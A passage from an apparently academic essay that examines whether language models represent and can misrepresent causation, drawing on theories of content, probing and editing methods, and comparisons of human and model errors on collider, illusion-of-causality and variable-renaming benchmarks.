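In his own forward-looking theory, Buckner proposes that a state's content is the property that properly functioning error-correction learning would make the state better at indicating, if it revised the state at all. Suppose an animal takes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and feathers, finds neither, and adjusts what it counts as a duck. No one has to tell it that the object was a decoy, because its own predictions failed. If such adjustments reliably improve its ability to pick out ducks, the state was about ducks even when the decoy fooled it.

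Buckner's motto is "fool me once, shame on you; fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". A frog that never stops snapping at pellets, however many it swallows, has no state that is about flies in this sense.

The citizen of Murcia passes this test, even though the church keeps praying until it rains and he may never discover his mistake. He also thinks about causes when he shuts gates and waters crops, and there he soon notices his mistakes. If coin tosses decided when the church prayed, he could learn from the results. His learning would tend to correct him towards the real causes, so his belief about prayer is a misrepresentation of causation.

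A system that learns only by predicting Murcia's records also corrects itself, but toward relying on prayer exactly as much as the frequencies justify, because that makes its predictions most accurate. It gets better at indicating correlation, so by Buckner's theory its reliance on prayer isn't an error.

Buckner also suggests a way to settle the dispute over whether chimpanzees represent what others can see or only where others' eyes point. He argues that an animal that represents seeing should be able to learn an open-ended variety of new signs of it. Similarly, a network that represents causation should be able to learn to use new kinds of evidence. If it started with the results of experiments, it should be able to learn to use the timing of events, or an accident that worked like an experiment.

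Language models fit the theory awkwardly because their weights normally stay fixed once people start using them. Buckner's definition still allows us to ask what further training would do. But he doesn't want to rely on learning in which an outside teacher supplies the right answer, because then the teacher decides what the state should be about. Pretraining avoids this problem because the model's prediction is compared with the next word in the text, but training on human rankings doesn't seem to avoid it.

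### Forced and unforced errors

Robert Cummins's *More about Error*, a chapter of a 1996 book, distinguishes forced from unforced errors, a distinction that seems able to separate tolerable errors from disqualifying ones directly. An error is forced if nothing in a system's scheme of representations represents the target correctly. It is unforced if the scheme contains a correct representation but the system picks a different one. Someone who has never heard of voles may be forced to classify a vole as a mouse, but a zoologist who does so makes an unforced error.

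We might then say that only forced causal errors disqualify a reasoner from having a concept of causation. This works well for the two answers of 0.52. A system that stores only how often prayer and rain occur together can't represent what happens when someone makes the church pray, so its error is forced. The citizen chose the wrong explanation, but his error is unforced because he knows that one thing can have two effects and could have represented drought as the cause of both.

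But some forced errors are compatible with having the concept. Imagine someone who can think of causes only as guaranteeing their effects. She can't represent the fact that smoking makes cancer more likely but not certain, so her errors about smoking are forced. Yet she still thinks about one thing bringing about another. A forced error is therefore disqualifying only if it comes from an inability to represent causation itself, and not just some kind or degree of it.

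Some unforced errors are not tolerable either. Cummins distinguishes what a scheme can represent from what a system can do with it. English grammar lets us put clauses inside clauses without limit, but people lose track at a depth of about three. We still think they know the construction because they manage simpler cases. A hypothetical network, however, might have states that mirror causal structure perfectly but never affect anything it does. Its errors would count as unforced because it has the right representation, but that representation would make no difference to its causal reasoning.

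Cummins suggests that new information should be able to remove unforced errors but not forced ones. We could tell a network that coin tosses decided when the church prayed, and see whether its answer falls from 0.52 to 0.32. If it does, the network probably had the means to represent the truth. If it doesn't, the error might still be unforced, because some unforced errors also persist after new information, just as the moon looks bigger near the horizon even to people who know that it isn't.

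He also separates the size of an error from its seriousness, since a tiny mistake about a mushroom can be fatal. We can't tell from either whether an error is disqualifying. A doctor who wrongly infers from a correlation that a drug works may kill her patients through a tolerable error. A program that only tabulates rainfall may make a disqualifying error that harms nobody.

The distinction doesn't replace a theory of content either, because we can't tell whether a network's scheme includes a correct representation of the causes until we know what the network's states represent.

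### Testing for a representation

Although theories of content differ, Millière and Buckner find that they have converged on two testable conditions. The information condition requires a state to reliably carry information about what it represents, and the use condition requires that information to guide what the system does. Harding's 2023 paper "Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing" turned these conditions into tests for language models.

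The usual test for information is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a feature off the network's activations. Suppose that a network reads short stories about pairs of correlated variables. In half the stories one variable causes the other, and in the rest the two share a cause. We train a probe on some of the stories and try it on new ones. The information that a state R carries about a feature z is

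I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Before looking at the activations, we are uncertain between two equally likely structures, which is 1 bit. If the probe is right about 90% of the new stories of each kind, its readings leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The activations therefore carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the causal structure.

That doesn't yet show that the network represents the structure. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a network might merely keep a record of its input, from which a powerful enough probe could compute the rest. For example, the activations might preserve the words of the story, and the probe might derive the causal structure from them. A probe can also learn the wrong feature. Millière and Buckner describe probes that seemed to detect whether statements were true but did worse than chance on the negations of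 those statements. Researchers should therefore also test a causation probe on stories in which someone denies a causal link.

To test whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers edit them. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model follows a singular subject with a singular verb. If researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and the verbs stop agreeing, the model was using that information. The change in output has to fit what the edited activations are supposed to represent, because almost any damage to a network will change its output somehow.

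### Diagnosing a causal mistake

Millière and Buckner also give a way to diagnose a network's errors. The researcher checks whether the state carries the wrong value. If it does, she corrects the value and sees whether the answer becomes correct too. Their example is a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, but we can also work through the procedure for an imaginary network that makes a mistake about Murcia.

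In the story that forms the network's input, the church prays because of droughts, and long droughts tend to end in rain whether or not anyone prays. The probability of rain is 0.32 overall and 0.52 when the church is praying. Asked what the probability would be if someone made the church pray, the network outputs 0.52 instead of 0.32.

We first apply the probe. If it reads "common cause", the network seems to have represented the story correctly and gone wrong afterwards. If it reads "direct cause", the network may have misrepresented the story, and we change the state to the value that the probe reads as "common cause". We then repeat the question about making the church pray and also ask how likely rain is when we only observe the church praying. The second question is important because its answer is the same under both structures.

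| Result of the edit | Rain if we see the church praying | Rain if someone makes it pray | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.52 | 0.52 | The network doesn't use the state here |
| Only the answer about the intervention changes | 0.52 | 0.32 | The state distinguishes direct from common causes |
| Both answers change | 0.32 | 0.32 | The state is about correlation in general |
| Both answers become erratic | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | The edit damaged the network |

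The second result would be good evidence of a misrepresentation. But the edit might lower all answers about interventions, so we should also try it on a story in which correcting the mistake would raise the answer. Suppose doctors give a useless medicine mainly to the sickest patients, who recover less often. A network that represents the medicine as a direct cause will predict that giving it to someone reduces their chance of recovery. If the edit corrects this mistake, it should raise the network's estimate.

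This also helps with the disjunction problem. If the state meant "causes or merely correlates with", it would have the same value for both structures, and switching it off should affect what the network predicts from observation. An edit that affects only answers about interventions doesn't fit that reading.

The diagnostic doesn't fully settle what the state represents, though. The researcher chose the labels "direct cause" and "common cause" when she trained the probe. The state might instead represent what the storyteller would call a cause, and the edits would have the same effects. Millière and Buckner therefore treat the diagnostic as fallible evidence that needs a theory of content behind it. They credit Chalmers with the point that the possibility of error is more something a theory of content has to explain than a way to find out what a state represents. In *Propositional Interpretability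 in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers says that such a theory should state the conditions under which a system has an attitude, such as a belief, towards a particular proposition.

Harding makes misrepresentation a third criterion, alongside information and use. Yetman disagrees, because whether a representation leads to success or failure depends on how the system uses it, as with the map of Toronto. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, find the criterion redundant for identifying beliefs. Even if they and Yetman are right that a state can qualify as a representation without this criterion, we still need something like it to decide why a network made a particular causal mistake.

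The tests are better at showing that a representation is present than that it is absent. If a probe can't distinguish the two structures in any story, the network may not represent them, or it may represent them in a form that a simple probe can't detect. On this view, an error is disqualifying only if the representation is absent, so a failed probe is only weak evidence of a disqualifying error. The evidence gets stronger if several kinds of probe fail and the network also answers questions about interventions as if they were questions about observations.

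### Words or the world

Dretske's, Shea's and Buckner's theories of content agree about some simple systems. On all three, a system that has only learned to predict Murcia's records from one another does not misrepresent causation when it bases a prediction on prayer. The theories are harder to apply to language models.

Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the disagreement by checking language models against five conditions drawn from different theories. The conditions are that internal states carry information about the world, affect behaviour, are used in familiar kinds of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and arose through something like selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five. Their main example for information and effects on behaviour is a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. For structure,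 they cite models' representations of colours and directions.

Musker and Pavlick's closest example to causation concerns words such as "mop". Whether people call something a mop depends on why it was made and what it is physically like. According to the theory they cite, the maker's purpose should matter little once we know the object's physical structure, because the purpose has its effect through the structure. They found that GPT-4's judgments, like people's, depended more on immediate factors, such as physical structure, than on remote ones, such as the maker's purpose. But they did not look inside the model, and they declined to conclude that it builds causal models.

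So the case that networks represent anything at all is stronger than the case that they represent causes. Evidence that a network's states meet one condition for a game board and another for colours doesn't show that any single state meets all the conditions, still less that such a state is about causation. Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favourable results, including evidence that the Othello network relies partly on a large collection of separate rules of thumb. They accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree.

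A common objection is that pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text. If a state's function depends on what it was selected for, the model's states may have the function of tracking words. When the model outputs the claim that prayer brings rain, its state might then correctly represent what people tend to write.

Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), reply that training doesn't end with pretraining. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, training on human preferences selects internal states because they help produce answers that meet standards involving the world, such as factual accuracy. Those states can thereby acquire the function of carrying information about the world. Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining alone might be enough in closed domains such as board games.

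Goldstein and Levinstein also reply that representing the world may be a means of predicting text. They add that the objection would threaten human thought too. Evolution presumably selected our brains for survival and reproduction, and we don't conclude that people can represent only those two things. But a model might predict text in other ways, so this reply doesn't show that any of its states is about causes.

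Human preferences are also an unreliable guide to causes. People who rate answers are prone to the illusion of causality, and they may prefer a confident claim that chocolate helps a country win Nobel prizes. Training would then select states for agreeing with the raters, and a state that produced this claim would be performing its function. A reward that depends on what happens would be a better guide. For example, training could reward a model only when a program it has repaired runs correctly. A state that tracked only correlations between lines of code and crashes would often lead to useless repairs, so training would favour one that tracked what made the program crash.

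In their reply, Mollo and Millière rely on human feedback to connect a model's states with the world, whereas Buckner is wary of letting an outside signal determine what a state is about. The same causal mistake by the same model could therefore count as a misrepresentation under one theory but not the other.

### Representation without the concept

Even if these problems were solved, and researchers found a state that represents causal structure and sometimes misrepresents it, the network might still lack the concept of causation. The psychologist Albert Michotte showed people a moving shape that stopped beside another, which immediately moved off. They saw the first shape launch the second, although neither affected the other. Their visual systems misrepresented a causal relation, but we wouldn't say that a visual system by itself has the concept of causation.

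Several of the theories don't claim to cover concepts. Shea sets beliefs and desires aside, and Yetman takes no position on whether a language model's representations are concepts. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Mollo and Millière also avoid saying whether the models understand anything, and asks what the connection with the world achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. The connection matters for our question because a network that doesn't represent causal structure at all can't have a concept of causation. But the proposal we started with is too simple, because a network that misrepresents causal structure may still lack the concept.

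In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) adopts Martin Davies's idea of tacit knowledge, which is a stricter standard than carrying information. To know a rule tacitly, a system must do more than behave in accordance with it, but it need not have the rule written down inside. Suppose a network correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and all the cats have pointed ears and slit pupils while none of the dogs do. Its behaviour fits a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. It tacitly knows either rule only if that rule describes the internal structure that produces its answers.

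Davies thought that neural networks couldn't meet the requirements for tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that transformers can. One requirement is causal systematicity: the same mechanism must produce all the behaviour that falls under a given rule. As preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge, she cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model's directions to the tower then went past the Brandenburg Gate.

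Applied to causation, this standard requires one of Shea's general procedures rather than a collection of content-specific steps. Disabling parts of the network could help tell them apart. If a single mechanism handles all interventions, disabling it should worsen the network's answers about prayer, smoking, chocolate, and X1 and X2. If the network has a separate mechanism for each subject, disabling one should affect only the answers about that subject.

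Tacit knowledge of a causal rule may not be enough for having the concept of causation. A young child who says "the keys are lost" and "the key is lost" has tacit knowledge of a rule about subjects and verbs, but she probably has no concept of a grammatical subject. She can't wonder whether "keys" is the subject of the sentence, or deny that it is. Similarly, a network with a mechanism for interventions might have tacit knowledge of a causal rule but no concept of causation. To have the concept, it would also have to be able to use what it represents to consider whether prayer causes rain, reject the idea, and work out what evidence would change its answer.

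## Do networks and people make the same mistakes on the same causal problems?

The parity argument excuses only the mistakes that networks share with people. To find out which these are, researchers have given networks problems from experiments on people. Most of these problems involve colliders, like the one about the flat battery and the empty tank. On a collider problem, someone who reasons about causes should answer differently from someone who only notices which things occur together.

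### A collider with numbers

Suppose two neighbours own dogs called Rex and Fido. Every evening, each owner tosses a coin to decide whether the dog sleeps outside. A dog that sleeps outside wakes you with probability 0.8, and nothing else ever wakes you. If both dogs are outside, the probability that neither wakes you is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so you wake with probability 0.96. Over 100 typical nights, this gives:

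| Dogs outside | Nights | Nights on which you wake |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25 | 24 |
| Only Rex | 25 | 20 |
| Only Fido | 25 | 20 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 |

You wake on 64 nights, and Rex is outside on 44 of them, so when you wake, the probability that Rex is outside is 44/64, or about 0.69. If you then look out and see Fido, the probability falls to about 0.55, because Rex is outside on 24 of the 44 nights that remain possible. If you see that Fido isn't there, the probability rises to 1, because Rex must have woken you.

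Explaining away is the fall from 0.69 to 0.55. Researchers often measure it by comparing the two cases in which we know about the other cause:

EA = P(first cause | effect, second cause absent) − P(first cause | effect, second cause present)

Here, that is 1 − 0.55, or 0.45. A thinker who doesn't explain away at all scores zero or less.

Now suppose you spent the night elsewhere, and a friend tells you only that Fido was outside. This tells you nothing about Rex, because the owners tossed separate coins, so the probability that Rex was outside stays at 0.5. Someone who raises or lowers it commits a Markov violation, which means treating variables as dependent when the causal structure makes them independent. The usual measure is

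MV = |P(first cause | second cause present) − P(first cause | second cause absent)|

and the correct value is zero. Someone who went by association alone might reason that both dogs go with being woken, so they probably go with each other. She would then think Rex more likely to be outside on hearing about Fido, whether or not anything had woken her.

### How students answer

The human answers in the main comparisons come from a single experiment by Rehder and Waldmann (2017). According to *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), 48 students learned about a collider in economics, sociology or meteorology. In one version, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. To reduce the influence of prior beliefs, the experimenters chose subjects the students knew little about and told some students that the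 same causes had the opposite effect. The students then used a slider from 0 to 100 to answer 11 questions, such as how likely high urbanization was in a society with high mobility and low interest in religion. A diagram of the causal structure stayed on the screen.

Nobody told the students how common the causes were or how often they produced the effect, so no question had an exact right answer. The figure of 0.45 applies to the dogs, not to the students' answers. But if either cause can produce the effect on its own, and the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should still make the other less likely. The two causes should also be independent when nothing is known about the effect.

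The students explained away only weakly. Dettki (2025) reports their score as 0.09 in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, and Dettki and colleagues round it to 0.1 in their 2026 study, which uses the same students. The students also committed Markov violations, judging one cause more likely when the other was present even though they knew nothing about the effect. According to Dettki and colleagues, Fernbach and Rehder (2013) and Rottman and Hastie (2014) had already reported that people explain away too little or not at all.

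When the effect was absent, the students still gave its causes a probability well above zero, which isn't necessarily a mistake. In the dog example, you sleep through 36 nights in 100, and Rex is outside on 6 of those 36, so the probability that he is outside when you sleep through the night is about 0.17. It would be zero only if a dog outside always woke you.

### Why people explain away too little

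*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that people add causes the experimenter never mentioned. They might assume, for example, that a passing lorry sometimes wakes you too, or that both owners listen to the same weather forecast, so the dogs tend to be outside on the same nights.

To see how much this matters, suppose that something else wakes you on 30% of nights, whatever the dogs do. The probability of waking is then

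1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.8) = 0.972

when both dogs are outside, 0.86 when one is, and 0.3 when neither is. Psychologists call a rule of this form a leaky noisy-OR, and the 0.3 is the leak. Suppose also that each dog is still outside on half of all nights, but on 55% of the nights when the other dog is outside and 45% of the nights when it isn't. The table shows what someone who reasons perfectly from these assumptions would conclude.

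| Assumptions | Rex outside, given that you woke and Fido is outside | Rex outside, given that you woke and Fido is inside | EA | MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent dogs, no other noise | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Independent dogs, other noise | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Linked dogs, no other noise | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Linked dogs, other noise | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

With both additions, the explaining-away score drops to 0.12, close to the students' 0.09, and a Markov violation appears. Other noise alone also weakens explaining away, but it can't produce a Markov violation. This account therefore explains both of the students' apparent errors only if they thought the causes were linked.

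Another explanation is that people reason from a few imagined cases. Davis and Rehder (2020) formalized this idea as the mutation sampler. In this model, a person first imagines a situation in which everything is present or everything is absent, then moves step by step to other situations, and judges probabilities from the ones she has imagined. Her answers would be correct if she continued for long enough, but if she stops early, most of the situations will resemble the first, with both causes present or both absent, so the causes will seem to go together. When Dettki, Lake and colleagues fitted this model to the students' answers, the average number of steps was only 3.7. The model fitted the answers better than a causal graph alone did, even after a penalty for the extra parameter.

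People who add unmentioned causes may be reasoning correctly, like the driver who suspected careless owners, but people who sample too few cases are making mistakes. Both explanations assume that people start with a causal structure and then add to it or explore it. Neither suggests that weak explaining away comes from lacking the concept of causation.

It is less clear which explanation is right. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* cites evidence that people fail to explain away more often when they learn probabilities from a description than from experience, and a study in which such failures were unrelated to time pressure. The second finding is some evidence against the sampling explanation, because people in a hurry should imagine fewer cases and so fail more often. However, people might stop after three or four cases even when they have plenty of time. Young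 children do explain away when causes always produce their effects, so people's difficulty seems to be with probabilities rather than causal structure.

### Coincidences

People also see causes where there is only coincidence. Imagine a doctor who records 100 patients. Of the 80 who take a pill, 64 recover, and of the 20 who don't, 16 recover. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, so the records give no reason to think the pill works. The doctor may still think it does, after seeing 64 patients recover with the pill and only 4 fail to recover without it. A common explanation of this illusion of causality is that people give too much weight to cases in which the supposed cause and the outcome occur together.

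*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* adapted the standard experiment on this illusion for language models. The models read descriptions of 20 to 100 cases in which the outcome was equally likely with and without the supposed cause, then gave a rating from 0 to 100. In a 2025 study with the same main title, all three models tested showed the illusion. So language models share this mistake with people, who have shown it in many versions of the experiment.

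However, a rating above zero can be reasonable. Suppose only 20 patients took part, and four of the ten who took the pill recovered, as did four of the ten who didn't. The standard error of the difference between the two recovery rates is about 22 percentage points, so a pill that raised the chance of recovery by 20 points could easily produce equal numbers. A cautious doctor might say there is no evidence for the pill without being sure it is useless. A high rating would be harder to defend, especially after 100 cases.

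### Chains and immediate causes

Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison in *Biased Causal Strength Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models*. In one scenario, about 320 people in total considered whether greater profits for criminal organizations would lead to more gender-based crime. One group read only about this link. A second group also read that criminalizing sex work leads to the greater profits, which made the link part of a chain. A third group read that the profits also had a separate effect. Once profits have risen, neither addition should change how likely they are to lead to more gender-based crime.

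People rated the link about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale in the chain than when the cause had two effects, and about 7 points higher than when it stood alone. The differences were significant by the usual statistical tests, but Keshmirian and colleagues also report Bayes factors slightly below 1, which means the data supported a difference no more than they supported no difference. We can therefore be less sure of this human bias than of weak explaining away. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that people may see the middle of a chain as a reliable mechanism, or may think a cause is better supported when it has a cause of its own.

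They then put nearly the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Luminous, all now several generations old. The models' ratings averaged 67.6 for the chain, 64.9 for the cause with two effects and 55.1 for the link alone. But the resemblance to people depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 showed no difference between the chain and the cause with two effects. The models matched people best between 1.0 and 1.9, and above that their answers became too random. Because the match depends on adding a suitable amount of randomness, it is weak evidence that people and models make the mistake for the same reason.

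The answer format can also change the comparison. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs* (Musker and Pavlick, 2024) compared GPT-4 with people on stories about mops and other objects. Even when people knew an object's physical structure, they let its maker's purpose affect their judgments a little, which is another Markov violation. GPT-4 seemed not to make this error when it answered only yes or no, but the difference disappeared when it used the same seven-point scale as people. Musker and Pavlick might have missed this shared error if they had used only yes-or-no answers.

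### Four models on the collider

Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave Rehder and Waldmann's collider problems to four models, which had to reply with a single number. All four rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present. They differed on the other questions, as the table shows. Its last two columns separate the two parts of explaining away. In the dog example, these are the fall from 0.69 to 0.55 and the rise from 0.69 to 1.

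| | Rank correlation with people's answers | Treats the causes as independent | Lowers one cause on learning that the other is present | Raises one cause on learning that the other is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.390 | No, less than people do | No, raises it | By less than 2 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.658 | Yes | Weakly | Strongly |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.677 | Yes | No, raises it | Strongly |
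| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.763 | Yes | Yes | By less than 2 points |
| People | – | No | Weakly | Weakly |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini avoided the students' Markov violations, but none of them got both parts of explaining away clearly right. Claude's answers were particularly odd because it treated the two causes as unrelated when it had no information about the effect, but when told that the effect had occurred, it rated the first cause as more likely if the second was present.

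Results for these older models also seem sensitive to details. An earlier version of the paper used somewhat different prompts and reported that Gemini-Pro failed to explain away and linked the causes even more strongly than people did. In the published version, Gemini did better than people on both.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues checked whether each set of answers was coherent by finding the probabilities and causal strengths that made a collider graph fit it best. The correlation between the best-fitting graph's answers and the actual answers was 0.77 for the students, above 0.82 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and only 0.50 for GPT-3.5. Adding the mutation sampler's early stopping improved the fit for people and GPT-3.5, but not for the other three models. By this measure, those three models' answers were closer than people's to what a causal graph implies, and they showed little sign of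 the human tendency to treat the causes as likely to occur together.

People and models didn't answer under quite the same conditions, though. The students' slider started at 50, which may have kept their answers near the middle, while the models wrote a number. GPT-4o's highest and lowest answers were 95 points apart, and the students' were 66 points apart. If the students were reluctant to move the slider far, their measured explaining away would shrink, because it is the difference between two answers. That reluctance would not create a Markov violation, since moving both answers towards 50 can only bring them closer together.

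### More than twenty models

In her December 2025 study, Dettki extended the comparison to more than twenty models, or 30 systems when different settings of the GPT-5 models are counted separately. Of these 30, 27 explained away to some degree, and 24 did so more than the students. OpenAI's o3 explained away perfectly and committed no Markov violations, while Gemini-2.5-flash-lite did not explain away at all when it had to answer at once. Eight systems committed Markov violations when they had to answer at once, counting any difference above 0.05 as a violation.

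Dettki also fitted the noisy-OR rule to each system's answers. Systems that explained away strongly and treated the causes as independent had leaks between 0 and 0.1 and causal strengths between 0.75 and 0.99. They answered as if the causes in the story usually produced the effect and little else did. Systems with weak explaining away or Markov violations had larger leaks, from 0.15 to 0.62, and weaker causes. A large leak can account for weak explaining away, as the noise could in the dog example, but not for the Markov violations, because the rule assumes independent causes.

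The 2026 study by Dettki and colleagues found that most models commit almost no Markov violations, though a minority commit them as people do. It also tested prompts containing irrelevant text, either meaningless filler or a sentence from another of the stories, so a problem about the weather might include a sentence about sociology. Many models then explained away less and committed Markov violations more often, but still less often than the students had. This comparison favours people, since the students saw no irrelevant text, and we don't know how much worse they would have done with it.

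The total score for explaining away compares the probability a system gives the first cause when the second is absent with the probability it gives when the second is present. It leaves out the case where the system knows only that the effect occurred, so a system can score well without explaining away. Suppose it gives the first cause a probability of 0.60 when it knows only about the effect, 0.65 when it also knows the second cause is present, and 1 when it knows the second cause is absent. Its score is 1 − 0.65, or 0.35, far above the students' 0.09, but learning that the second cause was present made it more confident of the first, which is the opposite of explaining away. Claude 3 Opus made this kind of mistake in the earlier comparison. So although 24 systems beat the students, we can't tell from these scores how many of them would suspect Rex less after seeing Fido.

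### Which of these errors could count against a network

Even with that reservation, the parity argument applies to both weak explaining away and Markov violations, since the students made both errors and most models made them less than the students did.

All three collider comparisons use the same 48 students, so the evidence about people is narrower than three separate samples would provide. People also differ a good deal in how strongly they explain away. But the conclusion requires only that people who plainly have the concept of causation often make these errors, which earlier experiments also support.

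It also doesn't follow that the models reason better about causes than the students do. Dettki and colleagues point out that their prompts don't specify whether to ignore causes that the story leaves out. Most models seem to have ignored them, while the students seem to have allowed for them. In real life, the students' approach is often better. For example, a doctor may know that flu and malaria both cause fever, and rule out flu in a feverish patient. If she then answered as the strongest models did, she would conclude that the patient must have malaria, overlooking every other illness.

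GPT-3.5 rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present, but it also linked the causes more strongly than people did, and it rated one cause as more likely when told that the other had produced the effect. We would expect all three answers from a system that treats each thing in the story as making the others more likely. Even when the effect was absent, GPT-3.5 gave its causes ratings between 40 and 90. The human errors don't excuse this pattern, because the students did lower their estimates in the right places. The pattern doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 lacked the concept of causation, but it is much better evidence of that than weak explaining away would be.

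### A concept or a textbook procedure

A model could give nearly correct answers because it has learned the textbook rule that when two things can each cause a third, evidence for one counts against the other. This rule describes explaining away, a standard topic in probability courses, and the students' experiment was published years before these models appeared. A good statistics student uses textbook rules too, but someone could apply this one without any idea of what causation is.

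The collider problems are not well suited to telling these possibilities apart. All 11 questions ask how likely something is given what we have observed, so they belong to the lowest level of Pearl's ladder. None asks what would happen if someone changed the level of urbanization. The causal part of the task is working out from the word "causes" which variables should depend on which. The models did this well, but they had to do it for only one structure.

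Suppose we reverse the arrows, so that the dogs always sleep outside and bark only at burglars. A burglar comes on half of all nights, and each dog then barks with probability 0.8, independently of the other. The probability that Rex barked is 0.8 if Fido barked and only about 0.13 if Fido was silent, so the two are strongly linked. But if you already know that a burglar came, learning that Fido barked doesn't change the probability that Rex did, which stays at 0.8. This is the reverse of the collider, where the causes are independent until we learn about the effect.

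A thinker who understands which way causation runs should switch from one pattern to the other when the story changes. Someone who had only learned to judge one event less likely on hearing about the other would get the burglar wrong. Causes that work only together would be another test. If a safe needs two keys and we find it open, learning that the manager used her key gives us no reason to doubt that the clerk used his. Dettki, Lake and colleagues mention that psychologists have tested people on several such structures, and they recommend comparing people with language models on them too.

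The fits to a causal graph count against a very simple kind of rule-following, in which a model memorizes a separate response to each kind of question. In both larger studies, the researchers fitted the noisy-OR rule to ten of a system's answers and used it to predict the eleventh. On Dettki's measure of the accuracy of these predictions, where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.937 and Gemini-2.5-pro up to 0.99. There is no particular reason to expect such consistency from a model that had only memorized responses. But a general procedure for calculating with probabilities would produce the same consistency, whether or not the model understood what the arrows meant.

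### What writing out the steps changes

Chain-of-thought prompting mostly helps weaker models. In Dettki's study, the lowest consistency score rose from 0.277 to 0.692 with it, while the median rose only from 0.933 to 0.941. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's correlation with people rose by about 0.5, to 0.845, and it began to explain away. The strongest models gained little. Many of them, including o3, are trained to work through a problem before answering, so they may have done so even when asked for a single number.

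When irrelevant text had weakened explaining away, chain-of-thought prompting largely restored it. This supports the view that at least some of the errors came from the test conditions, since they shrank when the models wrote out their reasoning. Dettki (2025), in her master's thesis *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, adds that when prompts contained distracting text, writing out the steps also moved some models from probabilistic answers towards treating the stated causes as nearly certain to produce their effects.

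Written steps did not always help. In the December study, GPT-4o and o3-mini explained away slightly less with them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violations got worse. Even where the steps helped, they might have done so by letting the model recall the textbook rule. Testing the model on the burglar and the safe, with and without written steps, would show whether the steps help it follow the causal structure or only recognize a familiar exercise.

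Weaker models and people may also make the same error for different reasons. If time pressure doesn't affect how much people explain away, their difficulty isn't simply that they answer too quickly. For a model like Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, most of the problem seems to have been having to answer immediately. The comparison isn't exact, because students given more time don't necessarily work through the problem in steps. An experiment could test whether students also explain away more strongly when asked to write out their reasoning.

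## Do causal answers survive changes of wording?

Collider problems leave open whether a model follows the causal structure or merely recognises a familiar exercise. One way to find out is to change the words and keep the structure. If an answer depends only on the causal graph G, the probabilities P and the question Q, so that

answer = f(G, P, Q)

then renaming the variables can't change it. If the answer does change, something else influenced it. That is why this mistake seems more serious than weak explaining away.

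If a model's answer changes when the names change, the causal structure may still have influenced it, just as a judge who is swayed by a defendant's accent may still be weighing the evidence. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model used the structure either, because a rule that ignores both the names and the graph would also give the same answer under new names.

### Replacing the names

CLadder, the collection of yes-or-no problems that Yu and Zhou used, dates from 2023. A computer program writes the questions, so researchers can make new ones. Each question describes a causal graph in words and gives some probabilities. In one question, an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of people who do, and the solver has to say whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The right answer is yes. In the original tests, GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions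 correctly.

Besides CLadder, Yu and Zhou tested models on CRASS, which has multiple-choice questions about what would have happened in everyday situations, and e-CARE, which asks about everyday causes and effects. Their main comparisons involve 14 models, five with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion to about a trillion. They left out two results for a small model that gave the same answer to every question. In 39 of the remaining 40 comparisons, accuracy fell when placeholders replaced the names.

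| Benchmark | Models | Original names | Placeholders | Loss in points | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder (interventions) | Small | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 | 64% |
| CLadder (interventions) | Large | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 | 47% |
| CRASS | Small | 74.8% | 47.8% | 27.0 | 54% |
| CRASS | Large | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 | 44% |
| e-CARE | Small | 68.3% | 57.2% | 11.1 | 61% |
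| e-CARE | Large | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.1 | 58% |

The larger models didn't consistently lose fewer points than the smaller ones, though they lost a somewhat smaller share of their margin above chance. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, lost 3.2, 15.7 and 15.1 points on the three benchmarks, less than the average large model on each.

The big losses on CRASS and e-CARE are weak evidence about causal reasoning. Those questions don't state a causal graph, so the solver has to know how things normally work. Yu and Zhou replaced every noun with a placeholder, which hides what the question is about. For example, "What would have happened if the glass had landed on a pillow instead of a stone floor?" would become "What would have happened if X1 had landed on X2 instead of X3?", which nobody could answer. These two benchmarks account for 26 of the 40 comparisons.

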